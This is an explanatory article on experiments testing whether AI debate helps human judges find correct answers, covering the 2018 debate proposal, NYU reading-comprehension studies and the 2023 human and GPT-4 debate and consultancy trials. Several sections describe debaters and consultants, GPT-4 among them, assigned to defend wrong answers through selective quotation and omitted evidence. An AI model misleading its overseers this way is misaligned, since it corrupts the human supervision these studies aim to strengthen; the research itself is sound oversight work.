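# Do AI debates help human judges find the truth? The experiments and their mixed results

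## What an experiment with human judges tests

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two debaters, usually copies of the same AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks the answer that seems correct. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model (a model judge). *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method. Since 2022, several research groups have run experiments with human judges.

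### The 2018 proposal

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when they can't, the training rewards answers for sounding true, whether or not they are.

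Irving and colleagues start from the fact that people can often check what they could not produce, as when someone who cannot do a backflip recognises one. On harder tasks, people cannot check an AI system's answer unaided because its flaws are too subtle to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on. In the game they propose, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information, and developers train both agents to win.

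"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, but that can be enough if the debaters are good, because a strong debater would have raised a better objection to Bali if there were one.

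"AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge mathematically as a fast, error-free procedure H that answers yes or no. By itself, H can settle only the questions it can compute directly. If one agent may supply evidence x about a question q, H can also settle whether there is an x for which H(q, x) is yes. If an opponent may reply with y, the question becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or whether there is an x for which H answers yes whatever y the opponent gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

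Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too hard to answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a million, and how many of those lie below 500,000. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

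For real questions, the proposal rests on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, agents trained to win will learn to be honest. Neither agent in the original game has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

### Why people have to be the judges

Unlike the procedure H, people sometimes misjudge the last step of an argument. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's correct reply may not persuade the judge, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that truthful arguments must have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human bias makes this advantage uncertain.

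Debate could make a judge's answers better or worse. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe it as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could end up with better answers than anyone could reach alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would teach the debaters to confirm it. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they call this only an intuition and do not know whether people are above the threshold.

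Errors that people share are worse than random ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a research note from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), identifies them as a weak point of debate. A protocol can average out random errors by asking a question often enough, but if everybody gets it wrong in the same way, the only remedy is to ask different questions. Exposing a flaw in an argument also helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, list some errors that people may share: giving too much weight to whatever comes first, mistaking length for quality or jargon for expertise, and overlooking fallacies.

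Neither mathematics nor experiments with model judges can show how people judge debates, although experiments with model judges are cheaper and have become common. Developers can now also run debate training with a model as the judge, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes. Irving and Askell wanted researchers to study human judges first. Because language models could not hold a debate in 2019, they suggested that people play the debaters too, which would make the study a social science experiment.

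### The common form of the experiment

The researchers take a question whose answer they know and offer two options, one right and one wrong. They assign one debater to argue for each option. The judge, who does not know which option is right, follows the debate and chooses one. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

Assigning sides departs from the 2018 game, but Irving and colleagues recommended it for experiments, partly since human debaters might otherwise be honest just because they prefer to be. It also makes judge accuracy equal to the honest debater's win rate. If honesty won against every possible liar, it would be the best strategy, and an agent trained to perfect play would adopt it. But an experiment can test honesty only against the liars the researchers could find, and Michael and colleagues concede that there may be a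 dishonest strategy their debaters never discovered. For the same reason, a single accuracy figure cannot establish the scaling claim that judge accuracy holds or rises as debaters become more capable while the judge stays the same.

Debates can be static, where the judge reads a finished transcript, or interactive, where the judge can ask questions between rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines both as having a fixed number of rounds, with the two debaters writing simultaneously in each. Interaction lets a judge clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also reveal that a human debater is lying through cues an AI would not give, such as the extra time it takes to write an invented argument. Michael and colleagues therefore held back each debater's latest speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

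Many experiments also ask judges how sure they are. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a judge gives ten answers with 80% confidence, getting eight right would show good calibration at that level, while getting only six right would mean the judge was overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Calibration matters because a supervisor can set aside a verdict that the judge marks as doubtful, but a confident mistake goes straight into training.

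Michael and colleagues score their judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. The rule is meant to encourage judges to report honest probabilities. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 70% of the time earns an average of about −0.88 per question by reporting 70%, and about −1.10 by reporting 90%.

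### Making the judge know less

Debate is meant for cases where the debaters can think better than the judge. In 2018 AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead. They built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows in front of a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel.

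The hidden-text design applies the same method to reading. Debaters can read a source text, and the judge sees only what they quote. Software checks each quotation against the source and marks the exact matches, so the judge knows which quotations are accurate. The judge needs some reliable evidence of this kind. Irving and Askell point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the judge never sees the coin.

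The texts usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading comprehension dataset with 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. The texts run from 1,500 to 6,000 words and average 5,159 tokens, counting punctuation. The question writers had to read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that were clear but hard. To test how hard a question was, the researchers gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. A question went into the HARD subset, which holds about half the total, if most of these people got it wrong but readers without a time limit agreed on the answer. When three new readers with no time limit answered a sample of HARD questions, their majority answer matched the official one on 89.1% of them, so some of a judge's "errors" in a debate will be faults in the question.

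Of the 381 texts, the most suitable are the 285 stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. One question asks what a character named Russell fears most, and the options include losing his mind and being lost and alone. General knowledge doesn't help with that question. The judge starts close to 50%, has no stake in the answer, and must rely on the debaters. The story is also far too long to paste into the debate. Michael and colleagues limited quotations to 1.8% of an average story per round. Experiments on these questions go back to 2022, when *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, reported that short written arguments did not help.

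Limited reading time is a milder form of the same handicap. In an earlier study that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people consulting a language model had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

The remaining option is to find judges who actually know less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public have followed, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A strong language model debates and laypeople judge, with no text hidden from them. This is closer to the situation that worries people, but it is harder to control because a layperson may already know part of the answer or, worse, hold a wrong belief about it.

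Researchers dispute whether hiding text from judges is a fair stand-in for the advantage future AI systems would have over people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the limitation artificial and expect future systems to outdo people in reasoning and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. A judge who lacks a page of a story needs only to see it, but seeing a full proof may not help a judge who cannot follow it. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

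### Helps compared with what

A judge accuracy of 76% after debates means little unless we know how well the judges would have done without them. The unaided baseline is their accuracy when they see only the question and the answer options. If judges get 52 of 100 questions right that way and 76 after debates, the gain is 24 points. Carro and colleagues use a similar baseline, asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. The unaided baseline is easy to beat in a hidden-text experiment, because the debate also gives judges quotations from a text they have never seen. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that some of the published gains come mostly from this extra evidence, and not from judges checking arguments better.

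In consultancy, the judge still receives evidence, but from one adviser with no opponent. This consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that judges could receive as much text as they would in a debate. Suppose the consultant defends the right answer on 50 questions and the wrong one on 50. A judge who accepts 44 of the right answers and rejects 22 of the wrong ones scores 66%, compared with 50% for a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer.

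Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person deals with one persuasive system and cannot check its claims. Consultancy is the worst case because the consultant must deliberately defend falsehoods half the time, whereas a model trained on human approval might mislead only occasionally. Kenton and colleagues think this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and Elasky and colleagues add that a consultant may argue poorly for an answer it would never have given.

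*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) therefore proposed an alternative in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If the model picks correctly on 85 of 100 questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 85%, well above the 76% from debate, but misses all 15 errors that supervision is meant to catch. Kenton and colleagues therefore report separately how often judges agree with the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues consider such deference the realistic danger, since people who know that a system is usually right may stop checking it.

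The accuracy of judges who read the full text serves as a ceiling. If those judges reach 90% in the same invented example and judges who see a debate reach 76%, the debate has closed 24 points of the 38-point gap between uninformed and informed judges.

The baselines can also lead to different conclusions about whether debate helps. For example, a judge answering questions about computer code they can read in full might be 72% accurate unaided, 64% after consultancy and 72% after debate. Debate would then be eight points better than consultancy, but no better than giving the judge no advice.

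## One or two rounds of written argument did not help

Samuel Bowman's research group at New York University ran the first of these experiments on QuALITY stories. Bowman explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that the group wanted people to answer hard questions about a 5,000-word story reliably without spending the roughly 20 minutes needed to read it. Language models of the time handled long texts badly, so the researchers paid skilled people to write the arguments. If good human arguments couldn't help a judge, there would be little point in training a model to write them.

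### The first experiment

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. The writers read each story in full and argued for one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters. They supported each argument with one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. The researchers did not tell the writers which answers were correct. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The two sides wrote independently and did not reply to each other. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half of the arguments defend correct answers.

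QuALITY questions have four options, and the researchers kept the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option counted as tempting if at least three of the five people who had skimmed the text under time pressure picked it, or if more than half of the people who had read the whole text named it as the best distractor.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. Then they started a timer that opened the whole story for 90 seconds, and after that they had 30 more seconds to choose. Judges could look anywhere in the story, unlike in the later hidden-text design. But at the pace Bowman assumes, 90 seconds is enough to read fewer than 400 of the story's 5,000 words.

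Each worker judged under three conditions in turn, never seeing the same question twice. In one condition, the judge had only the story. Another added the snippets for both answers, and the judge could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the text. The full debate condition also added the two arguments. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the selected evidence helps. Comparing the last two shows what the arguments add once the judge has the evidence, which is the more important test for debate.

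Parrish and colleagues report the percentages separately by which criteria the wrong option met. It met both in about half of the questions.

| How the wrong option qualified | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Misled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Best distractor for full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

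On the questions that met both criteria, snippets raised judge accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6. The order is the same in the other two rows, and also if one counts the questions that all three judges, or at least two, got right. The judges had plenty of room to improve, since Pang and colleagues put the accuracy of unhurried readers on QuALITY as a whole at 93.5%, even with four options to choose from.

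Judges with snippets and arguments did 3.7 points better than judges with the story alone on the same half of the questions. The whole benefit came from the snippets, but the researchers could have reported that debate helped a little if they had not also tested snippets without arguments. Having two people each highlight a few sentences, without arguing, would have worked at least as well, though one could still give debate some credit because writers who wanted to win had chosen the snippets.

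### A question about a retired spaceman

The researchers illustrate the task with a question about *Spaceman on a Spree*, a 1963 story by Mack Reynolds. Seymour "Si" Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, retires at thirty. His superiors give him a banquet and a gold watch, hoping to flatter him into a few more trips. Si instead goes to Manhattan to celebrate and visits the Kudos Room, a hotel bar famous for its celebrities.

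The question is "What clearly showed a sense humbleness presented by Si?" The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, and the wrong one is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer for the correct option argues that Si is in awe of the bar, is surprised when a woman called Natalie recognises him, and plays down his achievements. In the snippets, Si reflects that he had dreamed of such a place while alone in space, and he stammers when Natalie notices his space pin. The writer for the wrong option argues that Si has no interest in status symbols or a high standard of living and wants only enough money for necessities. In that writer's snippets, Si decides to retire on a limited income and wishes his superiors had given him something "more tangible" than a watch.

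All six quotations are genuine, and a man content with little sounds at least as humble as a man pleased with a bar. Someone who has read the whole story can see the problem with the second argument. During the banquet, Si is "grinning inwardly" because his superiors no longer have any hold over him. To celebrate, he takes the most luxurious hotel suite he has ever seen and insists on "nothing but the best". An opponent could have pointed this out, but the format did not allow it.

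The honest writer also left out the best evidence. Natalie admires Si's six exploration runs, and he replies "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon, according to the copy of the story hosted with the questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. None of the snippets includes that line. The correct answer is also open to dispute, because Si deliberately wears his space pin to the bar for a bit of prestige. A judge has a minute and a half to weigh two partial accounts of Si's character and can't check either one by looking up a single fact.

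### What the judges did with the arguments

Careless judging could hide a real benefit, so Parrish and colleagues made about one task in ten a catch trial, a task with an obvious answer. In the conditions with snippets, they attached snippets or an argument from a different question to the wrong option. Workers whose accuracy fell below 60% on at least five catch trials could do no more tasks, and 6.2% of workers were excluded this way. Median accuracy on catch trials was 88.9%. Most judges were evidently paying attention and could recognise irrelevant evidence, though they had more trouble with evidence that was relevant but misleading.

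The time limit is another possible reason the arguments didn't help, but longer limits made very little difference. After several people complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments in 60 seconds, a separate group of judges tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds while the writers were still at work. The small effect of extra time was largest for judges who had only the story. If anything, judges did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

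In the main experiment, most judges answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. The three extra seconds are too few to read two arguments, which can total 1,000 characters. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or looked at less of the story to make time for them.

A follow-up survey suggests that some workers skipped the arguments. Of the 91 who answered it, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21, or 23%, said they had ignored them from the start or had given up on them after finding them too misleading. The researchers could not classify the other 19 answers. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Neither reading the arguments nor distrusting them made a significant difference to accuracy.

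Parrish and colleagues consider general distrust a logical and perhaps even desirable response to a format in which one of the two arguments is usually false. But they had not intended people to stop reading the arguments. Judges who ignore both debaters avoid being misled, but they also get no help from the honest one.

The judges who did rely on the arguments sometimes used poor clues. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges choosing that answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra snippet raised it by 4.2. Yet arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length did not indicate which answer was correct.

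### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments did not help because they lacked replies, since the value of a debate may lie in each side exposing the weaknesses of the other. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, commented on Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, he thought, it would be significant news about debate or about human reasoning.

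In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, the same group (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added one round of counter-arguments. They kept the arguments from the first experiment and hired new writers to respond. Each writer saw both original arguments for a question and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, adding further snippets if useful. Writers again earned more for the harder job of defending a wrong answer, with a bonus of 75 cents for each judge they persuaded, compared with 20 cents for a correct answer.

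The researchers picked one question at random as an example. It is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer replaces the master with bounty hunters. In the second round, the honest side objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the captives. The dishonest side calls the opposing argument "deceptive" for hiding the masters' ill intent, and quotes a line comparing the captives to rabbits in a snare. The honest reply is better, but a judge who has not read the story sees each side accuse the other and support the accusation with real quotations.

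The researchers also chose their judges more carefully. They picked 32 freelancers from 144 applicants and, after a trial round, kept the 16 who had answered best once they could see the story. They raised the time limit to five minutes per judgement, based on the trial, in which three quarters of the selected judges had spent at most 101 seconds on the first arguments and at most 195 seconds on the story. At Bowman's pace, five minutes is enough to read about a quarter of a story.

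Each judge answered after seeing the first round of material and again after the second. In the comparison condition, judges had the story and snippets but no arguments. The experiment had no story-only condition because the first experiment had already shown that snippets help. As in the first experiment, the debates were static.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one option to full confidence in the other, with the middle position for abstaining. Under the first payment scheme, called "simple", a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. To earn the most, a judge should have abstained when less than 60% sure. But judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said in a survey that they did not like to look indecisive.

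The researchers therefore changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice below 75%, and told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. They call this second scheme "encourage abstain". The table gives the percentage of all responses under each scheme.

| Scheme and material | Correct, round 1 | Wrong, round 1 | Abstained, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | Wrong, round 2 | Abstained, round 2 |
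|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, snippets only | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Simple, with arguments | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Encourage abstain, snippets only | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Encourage abstain, with arguments | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Under the simple scheme, judges who had read arguments and counter-arguments were correct 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only snippets. The judges who had read arguments were also wrong more often, and more often wrong with high confidence. With abstentions excluded, accuracy after the second round was about 78% with arguments and 81% without. Under the stricter scheme, it was 83% with or without arguments.

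Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, a method for telling whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. After they removed abstentions, they found no significant effect on accuracy from the arguments, the second round or the payment scheme, alone or in any combination.

Under the stricter scheme, judges who read the counter-arguments probably improved between rounds because they had another look at the question. Their share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but judges who saw no arguments at all improved by a similar amount, from 63.3% to 66.7%. Both groups abstained less the second time, while their share of wrong answers stayed the same.

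*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that a model judge was equally accurate after one turn of debate between language models and after two. Training the debaters did raise the judge's accuracy.

The stricter payments improved reliability more than the debate did. Among judges who read arguments, they cut wrong answers from about 21% of responses to 13%. Abstentions also rose, from about 7% to between 22% and 26%. That trade-off may suit a supervisor who can set doubtful cases aside. However, the researchers introduced the stricter scheme partway through, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

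### The quality of the writing

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the research team read four stories in full and rated all the arguments about them from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing one. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack.

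These ratings come from the experimenters themselves and cover only four stories. People who knew the story gave the honest writers only a slight advantage, and judges who did not know it had to detect that advantage from the arguments and whatever they could find in the text.

While rating the arguments, the team noticed two kinds of questions. Some have one plainly true answer and one plainly false one, so the honest writer can point to the facts while the opponent has to lie or quote out of context. Others, surely including the one about Si Pond's humility, ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers can be defended even though one is better. Several raters thought these questions might be debatable to some extent.

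Debate helps an honest debater less with questions of interpretation, because there may be no single false statement to expose. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier experiments with debates about a short story, described a related problem in a reply to Bowman. People often sense that a text implies something without knowing which words gave them the impression, so they cannot defend the reading when an opponent challenges it. The evidence may also be spread across ten quotations that each prove very little. Barnes concluded from those experiments that debate would not work robustly on such questions, but guessed that the problem in the New York study was instead that its debates were too short.

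### What the null results rule out

An experiment can miss a real effect, so failing to detect one shows that there is no effect large enough to matter only if the experiment was precise enough to rule one out. A result of "no significant difference" can come from an experiment that ruled out a gain of more than a point or two, or from one that could have missed a gain of ten points.

Parrish and colleagues report no significance test or margin of error for the comparison between conditions in the first experiment, but the number of judgements allows a rough estimate of the margin. The published collection has 1,472 pairs of arguments, and three workers judged each question in each condition. The wrong option met both criteria in half of the questions, and that half received about 2,200 judgements per condition.

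If those judgements were independent, the 95% range for the effect of adding arguments to snippets would run from about four points worse to one point better. Each worker judged many questions, so the judgements were not fully independent and the real range is probably wider. A gain of ten points from one round of argument still looks very unlikely under these conditions, but a gain of one or two remains possible.

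The second experiment is less precise. Its published statistics on confidence correspond to an analysis of only 13 judges, and the researchers give no margin of error for the differences in accuracy. The 2.6-point deficit under the simple scheme could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The selection of judges may also have worked against debate. The researchers kept the people who did best when they could consult the story, and those people least need someone else's arguments.

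The researchers called the first experiment "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They said one weakness was that the arguments were independent of each other, and admitted that the time limit was more artificial than they would have liked. Even 120 seconds might have made people rush.

After the second experiment, the researchers went further and wrote that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension questions. That claim is stronger than their evidence, because they had tested only two rounds of prewritten text, with judges who could not ask questions and who had the story open beside them. They acknowledged that debate might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

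Bowman saw the first result as only a very slight reason to think debate would be hard to use in practice. After the second, Bowman's group remained broadly optimistic about debate but gave up on this task under these limits on time and discussion. In the group's next experiment, judges could not read the story but could question the debaters for as many rounds as they wanted. Michael and colleagues report that these judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

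## Debates between human experts did help

Michael and colleagues suspect that debate helped in their 2023 experiment, but not in the 2022 one, because the 2023 judges could not read the story and could keep questioning the debaters. They also used experienced debaters. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team who had competed for at least a year, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The other six were members of the research team, three of whom had debated competitively.

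The participants both debated and judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because a judge who had followed one debate would know too much about the story to judge another. After pilots in the autumn of 2022, the sessions ran from February to August 2023.

### How a session ran

The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. The researchers used only those that readers with no time limit had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could rarely win with a single quotation. For the wrong answer, they used the option those readers had most often named as the best distractor.

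In each debate, the judge first read the question and the two answers and gave a probability for each. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. From then on the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. On each turn the judge had to give new probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge could also ask for evidence, point out gaps or explain how the debate looked so far. A debater's speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The judge alone decided when to end the debate. Afterwards everyone learned the correct answer and filled in a survey, and the group met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong.

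The pilots had shown why the judge needed to take part. When the debaters argued until both agreed to stop, nobody cleared up the judge's basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon, because they knew the story and overestimated how clear their case was to someone who didn't. The pilots also led to the simultaneous openings, which force the dishonest debater to invent a convincing account without seeing the honest debater's opening.

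Other sessions used consultancy, where the judge could see which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, replacing the human debaters and consultants. GPT-4's instructions included two complete stories with example sessions from the human trials. The judges were people in all four conditions.

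### Scoring the judges

Participants earned an hourly wage whatever their results, so the researchers used leaderboards to motivate them. They ranked judges by their average score under the rule log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. The logarithm is 0 for a judge who puts 100% on the correct answer, −1 at 50% and −2 at 25%, and it falls without limit as p approaches zero. The penalty for continuing is light enough that a judge who is 90% sure can expect a higher score from another round if it raises that confidence by just two points. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their own answer, with no penalty for length, so a debater who expected to lose had no reason to keep the debate short.

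Michael and colleagues publish one session from each condition, all on the same question, which they picked because human debate succeeded on it and human consultancy failed. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

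In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. After these openings, the judge's confidence in the correct answer fell from 50% to 30%. Two rounds later, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he had taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge had also pressed the dishonest debater to quote more of the sale, and the longer quotation showed Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge ended the debate 99% confident in the correct answer.

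That judge had continued twice after the openings, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or −0.11. Stopping after the openings would have scored log₂(0.30), or −1.74. If the judge had put 99% on the wrong answer, the score would have been −6.74, so judges had good reason to be careful about claiming near-certainty.

In the human consultancy, a different judge questioned a dishonest consultant for eleven rounds. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and asked what someone defending the other answer would say. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called the case for the other answer a "tough sell" and left out the invoice in the stolen car. The judge suspected that something was missing but finally gave the correct answer a probability of only 40%, for a score of log₂(0.40) − 0.50, or −1.82.

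The two GPT-4 debaters kept relying on the same quotation. After seven rounds the judge called the argument circular and stopped at 65% on the correct answer, which scored −0.92. The judge's initial 60% would have scored −0.74, so the penalty for extra rounds outweighed the gain in confidence. In the GPT-4 consultancy, the model happened to be defending the correct answer and raised the judge's confidence in it to 99% in three rounds.

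### Judge accuracy in the four conditions

The experiment produced 413 sessions. In the table, a lower calibration error is better.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
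| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Judges did best with human debate. The researchers estimate from the debaters' ratings of the official answers that faulty and ambiguous questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%. Human debate raised accuracy about four fifths of the way from 50% to that limit, and human consultancy raised it a little over half of the way.

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. If the two formats were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. It remains barely significant in a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. A rough calculation from the numbers of sessions gives a 95% range of about zero to 20 points. Debate was very probably better than consultancy here, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The researchers found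 no significant difference between the two GPT-4 conditions, or between GPT-4 debate and either human condition.

Human debates took 32% fewer rounds than human consultancies. Each round of debate contained more text, though, so the amount of reading fell by less. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters of argument per debate and 4,000 per consultancy. Debates also revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% for consultancies.

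So judges did better after seeing less quoted text. This is encouraging because in the first 2022 experiment only the quotations had helped. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to support everything with quotations because the judge cannot trust bare claims, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. But the quotations in a debate come from both sides, and that balance might help judges even without the arguments. Unlike in 2022, the researchers did not test quotations alone, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of balanced quotations.

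Judges were also better calibrated in human debates, but not when they were most confident. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only slightly more often than the 84% for all human debates. If a supervisor accepted only these most confident verdicts, about one in eight would still be wrong.

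This overconfidence lowered the judges' average scores. A judge who reported 50% without taking part would score −1, and only judges in human debates averaged better than that. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. If they had reported 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds and about −1.0 after it. The rest of the loss comes from misplaced confidence.

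### Human and GPT-4 consultants

Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge of the wrong answer 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of all sessions with human consultants, they must have been right in close to 90% of the sessions with honest ones.

With GPT-4 the order was reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but 74% when it defended the correct one. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges learned to exploit this by asking it to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, which often made it give the truth away. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, while they had no equally clear sign when it was honest and so remained in doubt. They add that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar.

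There were only about 38 sessions of each kind with GPT-4, so the difference between 87% and 74% could be chance. Human liars fooled judges 40% of the time and GPT-4 liars 13%, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. It also explains why consultancy looked better with GPT-4 than with people. Because GPT-4 could not lie well, its sessions are a poor test of a method meant to catch liars.

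GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, the two sides together quoted 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what they quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3%. Judges also rated how well the debaters answered each other on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 1.6 and people 2.5. The researchers concede that GPT-4 might have debated better with better instructions. Replacing it with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, and the researchers see this as a hopeful sign for debate between stronger debaters.

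In an online discussion of the results, one reader thought a 40% success rate for human liars was far too low, because a consultant who refused to answer any questions would leave the judge guessing and should succeed half the time. Julian Michael, the lead author, replied that this would not work, because the judge knows which answer the consultant has to defend. An honest consultant would have every reason to talk, so the judge could infer from silence that the consultant was lying.

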